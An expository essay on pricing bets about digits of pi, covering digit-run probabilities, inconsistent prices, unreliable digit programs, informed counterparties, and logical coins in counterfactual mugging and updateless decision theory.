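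A bettor can still price a limited version of the question. If the digits behave like rolls of a fair die, the block starts at any given place with probability 10<sup>−10</sup>. The probability that it starts somewhere in the first *N* places is then about

1 − e<sup>−*N*/10<sup>10</sup></sup>

For the first ten billion decimals this probability is 0.63, so a ticket on "the block starts in the first ten billion decimals" was worth 63 cents before anyone had checked. An intuitionist could accept this bet because a finite computation settles it.

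In 1997 Yasumasa Kanada and Daisuke Takahashi found the block at decimal place 17,387,594,880. The 63-cent ticket therefore lost, but the wait was unremarkable, since 18% of random strings would have taken longer. In *A101815*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, Hudson lists six occurrences in the first 43.3 billion places, where we would expect about 4.3. Jonathan Borwein discussed the discovery in a 1998 article, *Brouwer-Heyting Sequences Converge*. Before the discovery, some people had thought the answer might never be known.

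Tickets on two equally frequent blocks can have different fair prices. Ten 7s in a row should start at one place in ten billion, just like 0123456789. But a run of ten 7s has a one in ten chance of being followed by another 7, which makes a second run starting one place later. Runs of ten 7s therefore come in clusters, with longer gaps between them. The exponent becomes −0.9*N*/10<sup>10</sup>, and a ticket on the first ten billion places is worth 59 cents, compared with 63 cents for 0123456789. Zach gives 22,869,046,249 as a place where a run of ten 7s starts.

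A ticket on "0123456789 occurs somewhere in pi" differs from the earlier bets because its price depends on beliefs about the whole expansion. Suppose that before the search a person had a credence of 0.99 that the digits behave like fair rolls forever, and 0.01 that some unknown law keeps this block out of pi. The ticket was worth 99 cents. Each stretch without the block is evidence for the law. After ten billion places without it, the odds against the law fall from 99:1 to about 36:1, and the ticket is worth 97 cents. Just before the block appeared, the ticket was worth 94.6 cents. If 100 billion places had gone by without the block, it would have been worth less than half a cent.

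For longer blocks, the two bets can differ in value by nearly a dollar. Repeating 0123456789 ten times makes a block of 100 digits. The chance that this block occurs in the 314 trillion known decimals is about 3 × 10<sup>−86</sup>, so a ticket on that claim is worth almost nothing. A ticket on "somewhere in pi" is worth nearly a dollar to anyone who is nearly sure that pi is normal. No search is ever likely to settle this second claim, so intuitionists who need a new example could use it.

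### Digits that fix other digits

The number 10 − pi begins 6.858407346. Each of its decimals is 9 minus the decimal of pi in the same place, so either number determines the other, even though its decimals look as irregular as those of pi.

Suppose a seller treats pi and 10 − pi as unrelated constants and offers 100 tickets on their googolth decimals, one for each pair of digits. Each ticket pays $1 if its pair is correct. For two unrelated numbers, each pair should turn up 1% of the time, so the seller charges 1 cent per ticket. The full set costs $1, so nobody can profit by buying all of it. But a customer who knows that the two digits must add up to 9 can buy only the ten tickets on such pairs, such as a 7 in pi and a 2 in 10 − pi. These cost 10 cents and pay $1 whatever the digits are, so the seller loses 90 cents to a customer who didn't have to compute either digit.

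Other connections are harder to notice. When we double pi, a digit of 5 or more carries a 1 into the place before it, so each decimal digit of 2π is odd exactly when the digit of pi one place to the right is at least 5. A seller who misses this connection, but knows that half the digits of 2π should be odd and half the digits of pi should be at least 5, might charge 25 cents for a $1 bet on each of the four combinations. Two of the combinations are impossible, so a customer can buy the other two bets for 50 cents and collect $1.

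Mixing bases creates the same risk. In base 16 each digit should occur one time in sixteen, so a ticket on a remote hexadecimal digit costs 6.25 cents. But the quadrillionth bit of pi, which Percival found to be 0, is the last of the four bits in hexadecimal digit number 250 trillion, so that digit must be even. If a seller still charges 6.25 cents a ticket, someone who knows the bit can buy the eight tickets on even digits for 50 cents and be certain of a 50-cent profit.

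The frequencies with which different claims are true over the same list of places are always consistent, because each is an average of consistent truth values. A seller who sets prices by frequency faces a sure loss only when the prices come from different lists, such as one of pairs of unrelated numbers and another of hexadecimal digits with no known bits. A bettor who uses frequencies should first use every connection that is easy to see, and only then ask how often the remaining possibilities occur.

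A logical inductor learns such connections in the long run. Its prices for the ten possible pairs must approach a total of $1, instead of the 10 cents the careless seller charged.

### A digit half known

Suppose a bettor runs a program that prints one decimal digit of pi for a chosen position. In past tests it was right 90% of the time, and its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. It now prints a 7 for a position the bettor has not checked.

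Before the run, the bettor's credence in a 7 was 0.1. If the digit is a 7, the program prints a 7 with probability 0.9. If it is something else, the program prints a 7 with probability 0.1/9, or 1/90. Bayes' rule gives

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1/90) = 0.09/0.10 = 0.9

A ticket on 7 is now worth 90 cents. If a second run also prints 7, and its mistakes are independent of the first run's, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 729 to 1. If both runs share a bug, the second may leave the odds at 9 to 1.

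The error rate alone does not determine the answer. Another program might also fail 10% of the time, but print a 0 whenever it fails. If this program prints a 7, the digit is certainly 7, but a printed 0 is much less reliable. The program prints 0 at 10% of positions because the digit is 0, and at another 9% because it failed on a different digit. When it prints a 0, a ticket on 0 is therefore worth 10/19 of a dollar, about 53 cents.

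Memory works the same way. Someone may recall that a digit was a 1 or a 7 but not which. If such memories are right four times in five and no better for one digit than for another, tickets on 1 and 7 are worth 40 cents each, and tickets on the other eight digits are worth 2.5 cents each.

Pettigrew's theory lets the bettor use Bayes' rule here, even though "the program prints a 7 although the digit is a 3" describes something mathematically impossible if the digit is not a 3. Before the run, the bettor has not ruled out any of the 100 combinations of a true digit and a printed digit. A printed 7 rules out 90 of them, and the probabilities of the other ten stay in the same proportions.

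The numbers come from past tests. Over 1,000 test positions with fair digits, the first program should print about 90 correct 7s and 10 wrong ones. The 0.9 is the share of these 100 answers that are correct, so it applies to the new position only if the program is about as reliable there as it was in the tests. A program tested on the first million digits may fail more often at the trillionth, where rounding errors have had longer to build up.

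Bayes' rule is still useful to a person whose prices are slightly incoherent. The seller who charges 9 cents for each of the ten digits might be asked to price a bet on 7 that is called off unless the digit is a 1 or a 7. The rule gives 9/(9 + 9), or 50 cents. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that adding a bet at this price does not increase the rate at which a gambler can force the seller to lose.

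### When the other side may know the digit

A stranger offers to sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays if the digit at a particular place in pi is a 7. The bettor has not computed the digit, but the stranger may have. A stranger who knows the digit would sell only losing tickets, so the offer is evidence that the digit is not a 7.

Let *k* be the probability that a stranger who makes such an offer knows the digit. An informed stranger picks one of the nine losing tickets at random, and an uninformed one picks any of the ten. If the digit is a 7, the bettor sees an offer on 7 with probability (1 − *k*)/10. If it isn't, the probability is *k*/9 + (1 − *k*)/10. Bayes' rule then gives a credence of

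(1 − *k*)/10

that the digit is a 7. If one such stranger in five knows the digit, the ticket is worth 8 cents and the bettor should refuse to pay 10.

If the stranger instead asks to buy a ticket on 7, the credence in a 7 rises to *k* + (1 − *k*)/10, because an informed buyer asks only for the winning ticket. If *k* is one fifth, this is 0.28. The same bettor should therefore pay at most 8 cents for the ticket and sell it for no less than 28.

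Seidenfeld and colleagues allow bettors to name a highest buying price and a lowest selling price in this way, and to decline any bet in between. In their theory, the gap reflects a bettor who has no single credence. Here the bettor starts with a credence of exactly 0.1, and the gap comes entirely from what the other person may know. The gap protects the bettor, who would lose an average of 18 cents to each informed customer if forced to buy and sell at 10 cents, because the customer would buy when the digit is a 7 and sell when it isn't.

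The ticket's value depends on the share of informed people among those who offer the bet, which may be much higher than their share of the population. Suppose one person in five can compute the digit, and all of them offer the bet, but only a quarter of the others do. Half the offers then come from informed people, and the ticket is worth 5 cents.

The right value of *k* depends mostly on who chose the position and how far out it is. Anyone with a copy of the record file can look up any of the first 314 trillion decimals. In base 2 or 16, digit extraction can compute digits much further out, so distance alone is not enough protection. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *The Computation of Previously Inaccessible Digits of π² and Catalan's Constant*, used similar formulas to compute digits of other constants that many people had thought could never be computed. At the googolth decimal,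 *k* is close to zero unless someone has found a secret shortcut, so 10 cents is a fair price for both buyer and seller. For nearer digits, the bettor can insist on picking the position at random after the stranger has named a price and a digit.

### A digit in place of a coin

Decision theorists sometimes replace a coin toss with the parity of a distant digit of pi, which they call a logical coin. The change makes little difference to an ordinary even-money bet. It matters more in a puzzle that Nesov (2009) introduced with a real coin in *Counterfactual Mugging*.

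Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and predicts people's choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if Omega predicts you would have paid after tails. You learn about the game only after the coin has landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again.

Before the toss, someone who would pay after tails has an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, while someone who would refuse has an expected gain of zero. After tails, paying just costs $100. LessWrong's entry on the puzzle reports general agreement that people who can commit to paying in advance should do so. The dispute is over what people should do if they made no commitment. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, they should keep the money. Under updateless decision theory, they should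 follow the plan that would have looked best before they learned how the coin fell, and so pay.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an equivalent game that needs no supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*<sup>2</sup> dollars. If Alice always shows low cards, she loses nothing when she draws one, but Bob knows that any card she hides is high, so she loses $1 when she draws a high one. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. When she draws a low card, she is tempted to show it, just as the person facing Omega is tempted to keep the $100.

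The card could carry the parity of a digit of pi that Alice has computed and Bob has not. Only one parity is mathematically possible, but Bob does not know which. To interpret Alice's silence, he has to consider what she would have done in each case.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the probability of one half in Omega's game comes from. It might be a physical chance if Omega tosses a real coin, but with a digit of pi it can only measure what someone does not know. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) uses this point to argue for paying. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is even, and otherwise gives $10,000 to those who would have paid. An AI that cannot yet compute the digit must write a program to face Omega in its place, and the program will have time to compute it. The AI only has to decide whether the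 program pays if asked. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

Any AI that gives each parity a credence of one half should accept that bet. The program must then pay even after it has proved that the digit is even. The 2012 post calls this startling, because the digit may look as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4, and it would give up money for the sake of a world in which arithmetic is different.

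One reply to the post points out that a logical coin also gives Omega more room to cheat. Omega can't control a fair toss, but it can compute many digits and then choose one that suits it. The offer itself may therefore be evidence about the digit, as with the stranger's ticket. If Omega rigs the choice with probability *k* so that it gets to ask for the money, the chance of winning falls to (1 − *k*)/2. At these stakes the bet is worth taking if that chance exceeds 1/101, so a person should refuse only if *k* is above about 98%.

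### What the person would have done

The millionth decimal of pi is a 1, so an honest Omega that uses this digit will never ask for the $100. To decide whether to pay the $10,000, it still has to work out what the person would have done if the digit had been even.

This is easy if the person cannot check the digit. Omega can imagine telling them "the digit is even" and predict their response, as with a coin. But a person with a laptop would find that the digit is odd. Another reply to the 2012 post objects that it is then unclear what situation "you verify that the digit is even, and Omega asks you to pay" describes, since a correct check could not show that the digit is even.

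A puzzle in LessWrong's entry on logical uncertainty shows how a bet on a digit of pi can be mispriced. Let *Q* be the false one of two statements, that the googolth digit is even or that it is odd. In standard logic a false mathematical statement implies everything, so *Q* implies that a bet on the digit will pay $1 billion. Someone with a credence of one half in *Q* should then pay $500 million for the bet, which is absurd. The mistake is easy to find for an ordinary ticket, because the bettor has not ruled out either parity but has ruled out a payout above the stated prize. To value the ticket, we only have to list the possible digits and read the prize off the ticket.

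Omega cannot do this so easily, because it needs to know how a person who can compute the digit would behave. The false statement that the millionth digit is even implies both that this person pays and that they refuse. Readers of the 2012 post suggested that Omega should compare the lengths of the two proofs and believe the shorter one. That might work if the digit is hard to compute and the person's rule is simple. But if there is a short proof that the digit is odd, both conclusions have short proofs, and the comparison may depend on irrelevant details.

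*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes another method, which scores each complete theory by the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency test, so theories with a false digit can still score well. The method had problems when Omega had to evaluate what an agent would do if a digit were different. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) found a similar gap in the theory of ordinary choices. A deterministic program takes only one of its available actions, and they wrote that no satisfactory theory yet explained what would happen if it took another.

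### When the digit could have been computed

The case for paying depends on the person having once been uncertain about the digit. Suppose that before hearing about Omega, a person used a program that is right 99.9% of the time and learned that the chosen digit is even. Their credence that it is odd is 0.001, so a promise to pay has an expected value of 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90, and they should not make it. Someone who only vaguely remembers that the digit is even, and is 95% confident of it, should still make the promise, because its expected value is $405.

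A person who can compute the digit only after committing is in a different position. Someone who waits for the answer and then refuses to pay if the digit is even gives up $4,950. By Good's theorem, free information never makes a decision worse on average, but the theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the payoff depends only on the facts and the choice actually made. Omega's payment for an odd digit depends on what the person would have done if it were even.

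How far back should a person go to find this earlier uncertainty? Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) illustrates this question with two imaginary machines, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. Omega uses the millionth digit of pi to decide which machine controls the universe and what that universe can produce. Because the digit is odd, the paperclip machine controls a universe that can produce 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>20</sup> staples. If the digit had been even, the staple machine would have controlled one that could produce 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>10</sup> staples.

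The staple machine asks the paperclip machine for control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit, since a 50% chance of 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips is far better than a 50% chance of 10<sup>10</sup>. Wei Dai asks whether the paperclip machine must also honour deals it would have made before it knew that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

Some readers answered that the paperclip machine should refuse because both machines now know the digit, and no world with an even digit exists, so the staple machine has nothing to trade. Others replied that the same reasoning would stop the paperclip machine from agreeing to the swap even before it could compute the digit, when the swap was plainly a good bet. One defender of refusal ended up unsure how to decide such cases at all. Another argument for cooperating is that about half of all such digits are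 odd, so a machine that met many such offers would do better by always keeping the deal. This is convincing for a long series of offers, but the original problem has only one.

The proposal to act on earlier credences has problems too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation, whereas a bounded reasoner keeps thinking of new ones. They list extending the theory to logical uncertainty as an open problem. Another worry, from the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, is that such agents may do worse on average in complex environments because they stay stuck with poor starting credences and fail to coordinate with one another.

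The argument from writing a program seems to me too strong to set aside when the person could have computed the digit only after making a commitment, because someone who would accept the bet beforehand has no reason to write a program that spoils it. The argument doesn't settle what someone should do if they never had the chance to commit. Both sides give the digit a credence of one half before anyone computes it, and they disagree only about whether that credence should still guide a choice once the digit is known.
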